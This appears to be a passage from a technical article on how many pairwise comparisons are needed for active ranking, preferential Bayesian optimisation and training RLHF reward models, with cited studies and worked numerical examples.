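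Errors in the answers increase the number of comparisons needed, by an amount that depends on whether repeating a comparison helps. If each answer is wrong independently with probability at most p, the program can repeat each comparison several times and take the majority answer, for a total of order k·log²d/(1−2p)². The factor 1/(1−2p)² is about 6 at p = 0.3 and 100 at p = 0.45. This assumes that p is below one half by some margin for every pair compared, which is doubtful for two summaries almost equally far from the ideal.

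A person who answers a comparison wrongly may give the same wrong answer when asked again. Jamieson and Nowak handle such *persistent errors* by comparing both items with other items. If C seems to lie between A and B, then preferring A to C and C to B counts as a vote for A over B. When too few items lie between A and B, the algorithm cannot determine their order, so in general it can recover only an approximate ranking.

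They tested this version on people's judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. With a two-dimensional map, the program asked about 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human judgments. The map disagreed with 23% even when fitted to all the data. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the map, and more questions would not have removed it.

### Choosing pairs when close items are hard to tell apart

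Without a map, the number of comparisons needed depends on how the chance of a wrong answer varies between pairs. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) cites an active algorithm that recovers the order from about d·log d comparisons when every answer has the same chance of being wrong. In the Bradley-Terry model, that chance approaches one half as two items get closer in score. Longer lists usually contain items with closer scores, so the number of comparisons needed rises much faster with the length of the list.

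*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses an active method that does not assume a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model. An item's *win rate*, r, is its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the rest of the list. In both models, ordering the items by win rate gives the same ranking as ordering them by score. In every round, the program compares each undecided item with a random opponent, then updates the item's estimated win rate and margin of error. It stops testing an item once the margins determine where that item belongs.

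To find the best item, with win rate r₁, this method needs a number of comparisons of order

1/(r₁ − r₂)² + sum over i ≥ 2 of 1/(r₁ − r_i)²,

apart from logarithmic factors. A clearly bad item contributes little because the program drops it early. If the program fixes the random pairs in advance, every item gets as many comparisons as the closest rival needs, and the total is of order d·log d/(r₁ − r₂)².

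If the win rates are evenly spaced, 1/d apart, the active total is d²·(1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is less than 2.7d². The fixed design requires on the order of d³ comparisons, so the active design saves a factor of order d. For a list of 100 items, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 38, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Active selection saves no comparisons when all the items are equally hard to place. This happens if everything in the top group has one win rate and everything else has another, because the program then has no easy items to drop. Real lists may be more favourable. Heckel and colleagues looked at the win rates from two online surveys, one on environmental proposals for New York City and one on education proposals for the OECD. The win rates differed enough that active selection would have needed far fewer comparisons to find the top proposals.

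A complete ranking requires separating each item from its immediate neighbours. If the win rates of d items are evenly spaced, each item needs on the order of d² comparisons and the whole list needs on the order of d³, so active selection loses its advantage. Active selection still helps when only a few neighbours are very close, because the program can concentrate its comparisons on them.

### Why assuming Bradley-Terry hardly helps

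Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming the Bradley-Terry model, when it is correct, reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no pair's preference is close to 0% or 100%.

Every item has to be tested separately. Suppose an item could be either slightly worse or slightly better than the best of the others, with all other scores fixed. Only comparisons that include this item can distinguish the two possibilities, and the information from each is proportional to the square of the small difference. The item therefore needs about 1/(r₁ − r_i)² comparisons, even if the program is given the formula that links scores to choices. Heckel and colleagues also showed that any attainable set of win rates can arise from a Bradley-Terry model, so assuming the model does not exclude the hard cases.

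This is consistent with the large reduction in comparisons from fitting one score per item instead of one probability per pair. Counting wins against random opponents also estimates only one number per item, so it gets that reduction without the model.

The exception is a list on which most answers are nearly certain. As the Bradley-Terry gaps between neighbours grow, the task becomes error-free sorting, and a method that uses the order can find the best of d items with about d·log d comparisons. Win counting still needs d²·log d because it uses most of its comparisons on pairs with predictable results. In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues' win-counting method matched or outperformed two specialised methods until the most lopsided preference came close to 100%. When some of the pair probabilities were replaced with random numbers, the specialised methods often returned the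 wrong item, but win counting remained reliable.

### Finding only the best item

An optimiser returns one option, so a complete ranking is usually more than it needs. With error-free answers, finding the best of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, because every other item must lose at least once. Sorting them all takes at least 8,530.

Researchers call the task a *duelling bandit* problem when the answers are noisy. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler must choose which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play without knowing their payouts. In the duelling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. Comparing an item with a random opponent is like playing a machine that pays out with probability r, so methods for finding the best machine also find the best item, with the number of comparisons given by the sum above.

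Most of that sum can come from a few items with nearly equal win rates. If the two best summaries have win rates of 0.70 and 0.69, separating them takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, even though choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Someone who will accept any item within 0.05 of the best win rate needs at most on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 comparisons per item.

*Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for finding a top group. If the win rates are evenly spaced, finding the exact top 100 of 1,000 items takes on the order of a million comparisons, the square of the number of items. Allowing ten of the 100 to be wrong divides this by about ten, because the program can stop trying to separate the items near the boundary and fill the last places with whichever of them currently look best.

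A comparison budget can also be too small for any of these guarantees to apply. *PARWiS* (2026) describes a method by Sheth and Rajkumar for such budgets. The method uses d−1 comparisons to build a rough initial ranking, then repeatedly compares the pair whose result would change the ranking most.

### Active selection in practice

The theoretical saving does not always appear in practice. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) compared Heckel and colleagues' 2016 active method with plain counting of wins. The items were the columns of two data sets, one with five columns and one with seven, and a language model judged which column would make the more interesting predictor. With budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons, the two methods estimated the win rates almost equally well. Sato found the active method too conservative to settle many pairs, and preferred plain counting because its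 comparisons can run in parallel.

Sato's experiment was a hard test for active selection because it measured the average error over all items, whereas active selection saves comparisons by leaving the easy items poorly measured. The safety margins matter even more. With the margins from Heckel and colleagues' proof and a 10% allowance for error, the program cannot settle any of five items until it has made more than 800 comparisons, however different the items are. Until then, it draws opponents at random, as plain counting does. Heckel and colleagues found these margins very conservative and used smaller ones in their simulations.

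Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests with 8, 16 and 32 sounds. Methods that paired sounds with similar current scores, or that chose pairs by how much information they were expected to yield, estimated the scores better than random pairing. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairing and sometimes worse. Most of the simulated sounds were far apart compared with the noise in their scores, and the judges also made random mistakes at a fixed rate. These conditions resemble sorting, so they favour methods that use the current order.

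*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses real votes from LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed language models. Its program sorts the models and keeps comparing each pair until the evidence is strong enough to order them. It accepts a higher risk of error when a pair is nearly tied or would take many comparisons to settle, and it favours prompts likely to produce a clear preference. The table shows the results for 46 models. A random order would agree with 50% of the votes.

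| Method | Share of votes used | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Heckel and colleagues' active ranking | 73% | 59.8% |
| Quicksort with adjustable error risk | 10% | 61.0% |
| Bradley-Terry fit to all votes | 100% | 62.6% |

Heckel and colleagues' method is designed to find the exact order, but many of the models are too close to order exactly. The sorting method can leave close models in the wrong order because such errors barely change the agreement. The main comparison, however, was with a fit to all the votes. Comparing the sorting method with a Bradley-Terry fit to a random tenth of the votes would show how much of the saving came from choosing the pairs and how much from accepting a less exact ranking.

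### Options outside the list

These counts cover only the items on the list. A Bradley-Terry fit to the list of 100 summaries gives no score to a 101st, which would need about 100 comparisons of its own to reach a standard error of 0.2. Scoring 100 candidate summaries for each of 10,000 posts would take 50 million comparisons, and the scores would not help with the next post. A photo editor's sliders offer no list to score, because the possible settings form a continuous range.

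Scoring a new option without fresh comparisons requires a known connection between it and the old ones. Jamieson and Nowak's map provides one if the program knows the new option's position and distance on the map explains the preferences. Kadıoğlu and colleagues instead learn a weighted sum of k measured features. They proved that, if the list is long enough, about k·d·log³d/ε² random comparisons are enough to learn the weights, up to a common scale, with an error of at most ε. Their proof assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the weighted sum captures everything that affects the choice. A search for the highest score tends to end at options with extreme features, where the readers have made few comparisons and a weighted sum that fits ordinary options may be badly wrong.

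## Searching a continuous space with comparisons alone

Neighbouring positions on a brightness slider give nearly the same picture, so a comparison involving one position is also evidence about nearby positions. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* uses this to search a continuous range of options. A program estimates the latent score at every position, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and uses both to choose the next pair to show.

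### The score model

The program starts with an assumption about how quickly the score can change along the slider. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, expressed this assumption as a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Under a Gaussian process, the scores of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the *kernel* gives the covariance between two scores. A common choice is

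k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the standard deviation of each score before any comparisons. The *length scale* ℓ is the distance over which scores stay similar. Options much closer than ℓ have almost the same score, and options several length scales apart have almost unrelated ones.

Chu and Ghahramani used Thurstone's Case V for the probability that A is preferred to B given their scores, Φ((f(A) − f(B))/(√2·σ)), where f is the score and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Statisticians call this a *probit* likelihood.

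Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all the answers gives the *posterior*, the distribution of the scores after the answers. It is not Gaussian and has no simple formula, so Chu and Ghahramani used the *Laplace approximation*. They first find the most probable scores by minimising

−(sum of log Φ over the answers) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where f is now the list of scores and K is their covariance matrix. This function has no false minima to trap the fitting program. They then replace the posterior with a Gaussian centred on those scores and with the same curvature there. The second term penalises scores that the kernel makes improbable, so the fit exists even with an undefeated option or a disconnected comparison graph.

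For a new pair with estimated scores m_A and m_B, the predicted probability of preferring A is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(2σ² + v)),

where v is the posterior variance of the score gap. The less the program knows about the gap, the closer the prediction is to 50%.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

An *acquisition rule* rates every possible pair by how useful its comparison would be, and the program shows the pair with the highest rating. Picking the pair whose answer is hardest to predict is a poor rule, because two equally good options split people 50 to 50 however often they are compared. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, point out that a program can instead pick the pair for which the probability that one option beats the other is most uncertain. But this rule explores everywhere, including plainly bad regions.

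*Duelling Thompson sampling* was the rule that worked best for González and colleagues. The program draws one random preference function from the posterior and finds the option with the highest average chance of winning under it. It then pairs that option with the one whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. The first option varies widely at the start, because the early draws differ, and settles near the best option as later draws agree more.

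A simpler rule, EUBO, picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected score, E[max(f(A), f(B))]. A pair can rate highly because both estimated scores are high or because the gap between the two scores is very uncertain.

The *knowledge gradient* looks one answer ahead. For each of the two possible answers, the program works out the new estimates and notes the highest one. It then averages the two peaks, weighted by the probability of each answer. Earlier researchers had approximated this calculation, but Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for the case where the current posterior is Gaussian. If the noise in the score difference has variance 1 and A wins, the estimate at any option x becomes

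m(x) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] · Cov(f(x), f(A) − f(B)) / √(v + 1),

where τ = (m_A − m_B)/√(v + 1) and φ is the standard normal density. Options similar to the winner move up and options similar to the loser move down. The factor φ(τ)/Φ(τ) is larger when A was expected to lose, so a surprising answer moves the estimates further.

### A search with four questions

Suppose the slider has only five positions, and the person's favourite is 75. Every score starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The length scale is 25, which gives neighbouring scores a correlation of 0.61. When two scores differ by 1, the person has an 84% chance of choosing the position with the higher score. The program chooses pairs by EUBO, updates the estimates with Wu and Gardner's formula, and approximates the posterior by a Gaussian after each answer.

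The first pair is 0 and 100, because their scores are the least correlated. The person prefers 100 but clicks on 0 by mistake. The table shows the estimated scores after this answer and the next three.

| Answer | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 over 100 (a slip) | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.00 | −0.63 | −1.06 |
| 50 over 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 0.07 | −1.31 |
| 50 over 25 | −0.09 | 0.42 | 1.63 | 0.42 | −1.31 |
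| 75 over 50 | −0.23 | −0.43 | 0.96 | 1.38 | −0.56 |

The slip makes 0 look best, so the program shows it again, against 50, the position with the most uncertain score. The person picks 50. Position 25 now has the second-highest estimate, partly because of the slip. The program tests it next, and it loses too.

At this point 25 and 75 have the same estimate, 0.42. But the program has shown 25 and not 75, so the gap between 50 and 75 is more uncertain than the gap between 50 and 25. Position 75 therefore has a 22% chance of being better than 50, compared with 14% for 25. The program shows 75 against 50, and the person picks 75. A fifth question would repeat this pair, because one noisy answer leaves the order in doubt.

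### Why overestimates get corrected

In the best-of-N example, the optimiser returned a summary that no person had seen, so nothing could reveal that its score was too high. Here, a high score makes an option more likely to appear in the next pair. If that score is too high, the option tends to lose, which lowers its estimate and those of its neighbours. The slip in the example put position 0 on top for only one question.

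Underestimates last longer because the program is less likely to ask about options with low scores. The same slip gave position 100 a low score, and none of the next three questions included it. If 100 had been the favourite, the program would have taken longer to find it. The acquisition rule therefore has to sometimes choose options with low but uncertain scores. González and colleagues tested an earlier rule that chose pairs greedily, and they attributed its poor performance to the greediness and to badly calibrated uncertainty.

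The correction also ends with the last question. Wu and Gardner's program returns the setting with the highest estimated score, which can be one that nobody has compared. One more comparison, between that setting and the best one already shown, would check this choice.

### How many questions searches have taken

Researchers usually test these methods on mathematical functions with known peaks and simulate the answers, but some have used real people. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, had people tune robots by watching them move. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, asked two traffic experts in Amsterdam to choose among 75 traffic-control settings, each described by 11 measures of delay and queue length.

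| Work | Task | Dimensions | Questions or trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues | Test functions | 1–2 | 200 |
| Wu and Gardner | Test functions | 2–7 | 108–128 |
| Menn, Stenger and Trimpe | Robots tuned by people | 2–4 | 15–20 |
| Zintgraf and colleagues | Traffic settings | 11 | 20–22 |

Only the traffic experts decided for themselves when to stop. The other figures are budgets that the researchers set, so they don't show how many questions a search needed.

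Sharing information between neighbouring options greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. On one two-dimensional function, González and colleagues also ran a duelling-bandit method that treated about a thousand grid points as separate items. It could not start to improve until it had tried every point, and had almost converged after 4,000 comparisons. The choice of pairs also matters. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, fitted González and colleagues' model to 2,000 random comparisons on the same function. The option it recommended had a value of 0.11, while the best (lowest) possible value was −1.03.

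Wu and Gardner's simulated people made mistakes in either 10% or 30% of comparisons among the top 1% of options. At the lower error rate, the knowledge gradient beat the other rules on five of the six functions. But it finished slightly behind EUBO in a separate case study where the simulated answers contained no errors. The rule was designed to allow for errors, so it avoided close comparisons too much.

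In one of the robot experiments, three lab members tuned two timing parameters of a quadcopter's backflip. They started from the same setting, and after 15 trials each, one had a small flip, one a round flip and one a fast flip. This shows that the search followed their tastes, but nobody knows how much better a longer search would have done. Being satisfied with a setting may not mean that it is the best one. The two traffic experts were satisfied after 22 and 20 pairwise questions, but with different settings. When they ranked several settings at once, both chose the same one, so at least one of them had been satisfied with two different settings.

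### Comparisons and numerical measurements

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that, for common kernels, a search needs a number of comparisons of the same order as the number of numerical measurements it would need, even though a comparison returns only one bit.

Their result concerns *regret*, the total loss from showing people options that are worse than the best one. An option's loss is the probability that a person would prefer the best option to it, minus one half. The regret R(T) averages the losses of the two options in each pair and adds these averages over T comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors,

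R(T) is at most of order √(Γ(T)·T).

Here Γ(T) is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T comparisons can reveal about the score function under the chosen kernel. The average loss per comparison is of order √(Γ(T)/T), so it shrinks towards zero if Γ(T) grows more slowly than T.

For the kernel given earlier, Γ(T) grows only like a power of log T. The program needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to find an option that loses to the best one at most 50% + ε of the time, though this omits logarithmic factors that grow with the dimension. *Matérn* kernels allow rougher functions, and with d dimensions and smoothness ν, the program needs on the order of 1/ε^(2+d/ν) comparisons. If ν is 2.5, halving ε takes about 7 times as many comparisons in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten.

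The Matérn rate matches the known minimum for searches that measure the score directly, with noise. This is less surprising given that comparisons are nearly as good as measurements when the options are close, though much worse when they are not. Under the Thurstone model, seeing only which of two equally good options has the larger perceived value gives 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the score gap that seeing the noisy difference between the two values would give. When the gap is three times as large as the noise, it gives only 1.5%.

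Kayal and colleagues' algorithm is designed to reach close pairs quickly. In each round, it repeatedly compares the pair whose preference is most uncertain, then discards every option that is very probably worse than some other. With 10,000 comparisons in total, the first round has 100 and the second has 1,000, so the algorithm discards the worst options early. Earlier bounds allowed for lopsided pairs throughout the search, so they contained the square of a factor that exceeds 22,000 when scores range from −5 to 5.

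The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it does not show that one comparison equals one measurement. It also assumes that the kernel is right. The known minimum applies to Gaussian noise, whereas Bradley-Terry corresponds to Gumbel noise, so Kayal and colleagues present the match as an informal argument that their bound is tight. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe found a similar result in simulations. With ten trials per dimension, their comparison-based method did about as well as one that received noisy numerical scores.

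### Where the method breaks down

The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. With ten positions on each slider, two sliders give 10,000 ordered pairs of settings and six sliders give a trillion. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that a single comparison gives little information in a high-dimensional space. González and colleagues' version adds to the problem by modelling the preference for each pair directly, which doubles the number of dimensions. Mikkola and colleagues instead ask the person to move a slider along a line through the space and stop at the best point. Each answer takes more effort than a pairwise comparison, but in tests with up to 20 dimensions and 100 questions, this method clearly beat pairwise comparisons, even when the program chose the lines at random.

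The computing time for a standard Gaussian process fit also rises, in proportion to the cube of the number of distinct options compared. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives this poor scaling as a reason Gaussian processes are less suitable for training large language models.

A badly chosen kernel can prevent the self-correction described above. In the slider example, raising the length scale from 25 to 100 would mean assuming that the scores of neighbouring positions almost certainly differ by less than 1. The program would then assign little uncertainty to positions it had never shown, and could miss a narrow peak among them. If the length scale is too short, each answer reveals almost nothing about other positions, and the search becomes as slow as ranking a list. Programs usually estimate the length scale from the answers,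 but there are few answers at the start, when the choice matters most.

Other assumptions can help early in a search but harm it later. Zintgraf and colleagues began some simulated searches by assuming that the score rises linearly with every measure of quality. This sped up the search during the first few questions, but keeping the assumption throughout led to a worse final choice than never making it. Dropping it after five questions avoided the problem.

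People cause different errors. If a tired person's answers become twice as noisy, a close pair needs about four times as many comparisons. More seriously, Ou and colleagues note that people may change their aims during a search, while the model assumes one fixed score function. If someone comes to prefer darker pictures halfway through, their earlier answers still pull the estimates towards brighter ones. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* describes a model that can represent circular preferences because it doesn't give each option a single score. But if the preferences really are circular, there may be no best option.

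### Local search in many dimensions

A program can avoid many of the extra comparisons that high dimensions require if it doesn't try to learn the score everywhere. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) adapts three methods that search only near a promising option. The first chooses new options inside a *trust region*, a box around the best option so far. The box grows after a run of wins for the new options and shrinks after a run of losses. The second makes about as many local comparisons as there are dimensions, estimates which direction increases the score, and takes a step that way. The third also estimates the curvature of the score to help decide how far to step.

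Tests of these methods used simulated functions with 8 to 96 dimensions and ten comparisons per dimension. Local search did best on rough functions with many dimensions. On smooth functions its advantage was smaller, and a bad pair of starting points could trap it near a poor peak. The trust-region method was the most reliable because its box started wide.

The largest test involved a simulated walking robot with 102 control parameters. The program started from the best of 510 random settings, then ran 1,020 more trials. The trust-region method found the best final setting. Zintgraf and colleagues' participants answered about 15 pairwise questions a minute when comparing job offers. At that rate, 1,020 comparisons would take 68 minutes, plus the time to watch the robot walk. The purely local methods were less reliable without a good starting point, so they should help most when a person already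 has a reasonable setting.

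## Comparisons needed to train a reward model

A Gaussian process can share evidence between two slider positions because the distance between them is obvious. There is no such obvious distance between two summaries of a forum post, which may make the same point in different words or differ by one word that reverses the meaning. A reward model therefore relies on what a language model, already trained to predict large amounts of text, has learned about which texts are similar. Tens of thousands of comparisons can then be enough to train the reward model to score any number of responses.

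### One network in place of separate scores

The training objective is still the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. Let r(x, y) be the number that the network returns for post x and summary y, and let y_w and y_l be the summaries that the reader picked and rejected. Stiennon and colleagues minimise

loss = −average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ is the logistic function. If the picked summary already scores 1 higher than the other, its loss is 0.31, and the training step widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. If the picked summary scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the strength is 0.73.

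Each training step changes parameters that every score depends on, so one comparison also moves the scores of summaries that nobody has compared. Fitting a separate score to each response would be useless with this kind of data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that LMArena gathered an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per language model, while a response in reward-model data usually appears in only one. If each of a thousand responses appears in one comparison, the data form 500 disconnected pairs, each with an undefeated winner, so maximum likelihood has no finite fit for separate scores.

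### What pretrained features contribute

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest kind of reward model. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, its *features* φ(x, y), and the score is a weighted sum of them. The gap between two responses' scores is the same weighted sum of the differences in their features, so fitting the weights to comparisons is an ordinary logistic regression. LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, produces 4,096 features, so there are 4,096 weights to learn however many responses the data contain.

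For d parameters and n comparisons, the error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their result requires the compared responses to differ in every direction that affects the score. If the two responses in each pair always have the same length, for example, length cancels out of every feature difference. No number of comparisons will then show how length affects readers' preferences, but an optimiser can still change it.

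Reward models work with far fewer comparisons than parameters, although the √(d/n) rate alone would suggest that they need more. Developers usually retrain the whole network, which has billions of parameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with up to 13 billion parameters on at most 64,000 comparisons. Readers' preferences probably depend on a few qualities that pretraining has already made easy to pick out, so most of the parameters hardly need to change.

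Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, model this with a graph of responses. Some links are comparisons, and others join responses whose scores are already related in the pretrained network. The uncertainty about the score gap between two responses is the variance that builds up along the path between them, much as in the chain design. The pretrained links join the disconnected pairs and shorten these paths. They also propose generating responses as a tree, so that many share an opening and differ only later, and prove that this can reduce the uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n/log log n. In tests on three language tasks, the tree design won an average of 65% of contests against the usual designs.

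### Convergence and order consistency

Sun and colleagues proved that a neural reward model's predicted choice probabilities approach the real ones as comparisons accumulate. They measure the error by the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, with a cap on extreme terms. If the network's fit is close enough to the best possible one, the error is at most of order

n^(−s/(s+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, and s is larger when the true reward changes more smoothly with them.

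When s = 4, halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons with four features and more than 10³⁰⁰ times as many with 4,096. The theorem shows that the method converges, but it gives no usable estimate of how many comparisons are needed unless the preferences depend on only a few features.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it can select the right response even if the reward model gets every choice probability wrong. They call this requirement *order consistency*: whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it must also have a higher proxy reward. Any increasing function of the true reward meets it.

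They also proved that a model that agrees with nearly all of the noisy labels must put most pairs in the right order. But the model would have to agree with more than 99% of the labels to guarantee that even 70% of pairs were in the right order, and human labels are far too inconsistent for a model to agree with them that often.

Order consistency suggests a simpler training method. An ordinary classifier can learn to predict whether a response won its comparison, without seeing the other response, and its output can serve as the score. Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, using a gold reward model as the labeller and best-of-500 as the optimiser. Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose, and it improved more steadily as the data grew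 from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Comparing responses to two different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were of similar quality. This result may not hold when people make the comparisons. A gold reward model scores every response on one scale, but a person may struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a good poem.

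### When a Bradley-Terry score can represent the data

Preferences need not fit any set of scores, and the way a team assembles its pairs can decide whether they do. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition based on how the winning and losing responses arise. If each prompt has one distribution of winners, p₊, and one of losers, p₋, and the two responses are independent draws from them, a Bradley-Terry score always exists. It is

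r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

If winners and losers are drawn independently, a response that is three times as common among winners as among losers gets a Bradley-Terry score of log 3. Conversely, any preferences that fit Bradley-Terry scores could have arisen from such independent draws. Independence is doubtful when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, because the two texts are closely related.

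When no set of scores can match people's preferences exactly, training returns the Bradley-Terry model that fits best on average over the pairs in the data. Changing which pairs people see can therefore change the scores, even with unlimited comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues distorted a set of artificial preferences so that no score could represent them. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the undistorted preferences.

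### Choosing the winner from N candidates

Teams often build a training pair by generating N responses, finding the best and pairing it with one of the others. The same three researchers analysed this practice in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). The simplest case to work out is one in which the loser is a separate random draw. Best-of-N makes a response of rank u about N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before, so the formula above gives a score of

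(N − 1) · log u,

plus a constant. This keeps the order of the true rewards but discards their sizes. The gap between two responses now depends on where they rank among the generator's outputs.

With N = 16, a response that beats 99% of the others scores 10.2 above the median response, but one that beats 99.9% scores only 0.14 higher than that. An optimiser has to choose among responses this good, and a small error in the learned scores can reverse their order. If the loser is instead the worst of another N draws, the score becomes (N − 1)·log(u/(1 − u)), which keeps the scores of the top responses far apart.

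In practice both responses come from the same N candidates, and no Bradley-Terry score fits exactly. The formulas become good approximations as N grows.

A larger N widens most score gaps, which makes the order easier to learn, but it also concentrates the data on comparisons with the very best responses. The comparison graph then resembles a star, with few links between mid-quality responses. On artificial data, N = 8 did better than N = 2 when there were few pairs, but up to 10 percentage points worse when there were 131,072.

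On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce. But a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N, not about log₂ N as they assume, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N saves labelling only if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long texts.

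### What more comparisons buy

In an early test from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, or a little over three points across the whole range. Doubling the model size added about 1.8 points. If the trend for data continued, raising accuracy by another five points would take about 1.5 million comparisons. Labellers had already spent thousands of hours on the full set of 64,832.

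The trend can't continue indefinitely, because people disagree. Two of the researchers gave the same answer on 73% of pairs, and labellers matched researchers on 77%. The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be higher than these figures, because a perfect model would always predict the majority answer, while individual people sometimes disagree with the majority. If two people agree on 73% of pairs, a perfect model would match one person's answers between 73% and 84% of the time. It would score 73% if people were evenly split on about half the pairs and unanimous on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single person.

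Later studies have trained useful reward models on a similar number of comparisons or fewer. Sun and colleagues used at most 40,000, and Gao and colleagues put the minimum for their reward models at about 2,000. The kind of comparison can matter more than doubling the number a few times. In their first 2026 paper, Pukdee and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and fitted a weighted sum of features from the same language model to each set. They then tested the four resulting models on general-purpose prompts from UltraFeedback.

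| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

*Connectivity* extends the spectral gap of a comparison graph to reward models. It is low when two score functions can agree closely on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so a model learns less from their pairs about what makes an ordinary answer good. UltraFeedback had an advantage because its prompts matched the test prompts. Closing the eight-point gap between the first and last rows would take more than seven doublings at 1.1 points per doubling, although that rate comes from a different task.

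Labelling errors also increase the number of comparisons needed. If every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, the 1/(1 − 2p)² rule from active ranking implies that a 30% error rate requires about five times as many comparisons as a 5% error rate. Training on the same data more than once can offset a little of this increase. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that eight of their eighteen best reward models had been trained for two passes over the data, although developers usually stop after one for fear of overfitting.

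### Why held-out accuracy is a poor guide to optimisation

Held-out accuracy is an average over test pairs, few of which resemble the choices an optimiser makes. In a random pair of responses to the same prompt, the chance that both are among the best 1% is one in 10,000, so a test set of 5,000 random pairs has about a 61% chance of containing no such pair. Best-of-1,000 sampling, however, produces about ten candidates of this quality for every prompt, and its result depends on how the reward model ranks them and whether it scores any of the others too highly.

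Stiennon and colleagues found a weakness of this kind when they asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a second group of people preferred the edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. An optimiser can exploit this bias towards longer summaries on every post, whatever the model's average accuracy.

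Benchmark responses also usually come from language models other than the policy being trained, whereas reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to responses that the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can be misleading for this reason. It also shows that accuracy does not measure the spread of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the order and the accuracy unchanged. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, which would still choose the same response, but not for reinforcement learning, because a policy that learns from such small differences improves very slowly.

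### Tests against the optimised policy

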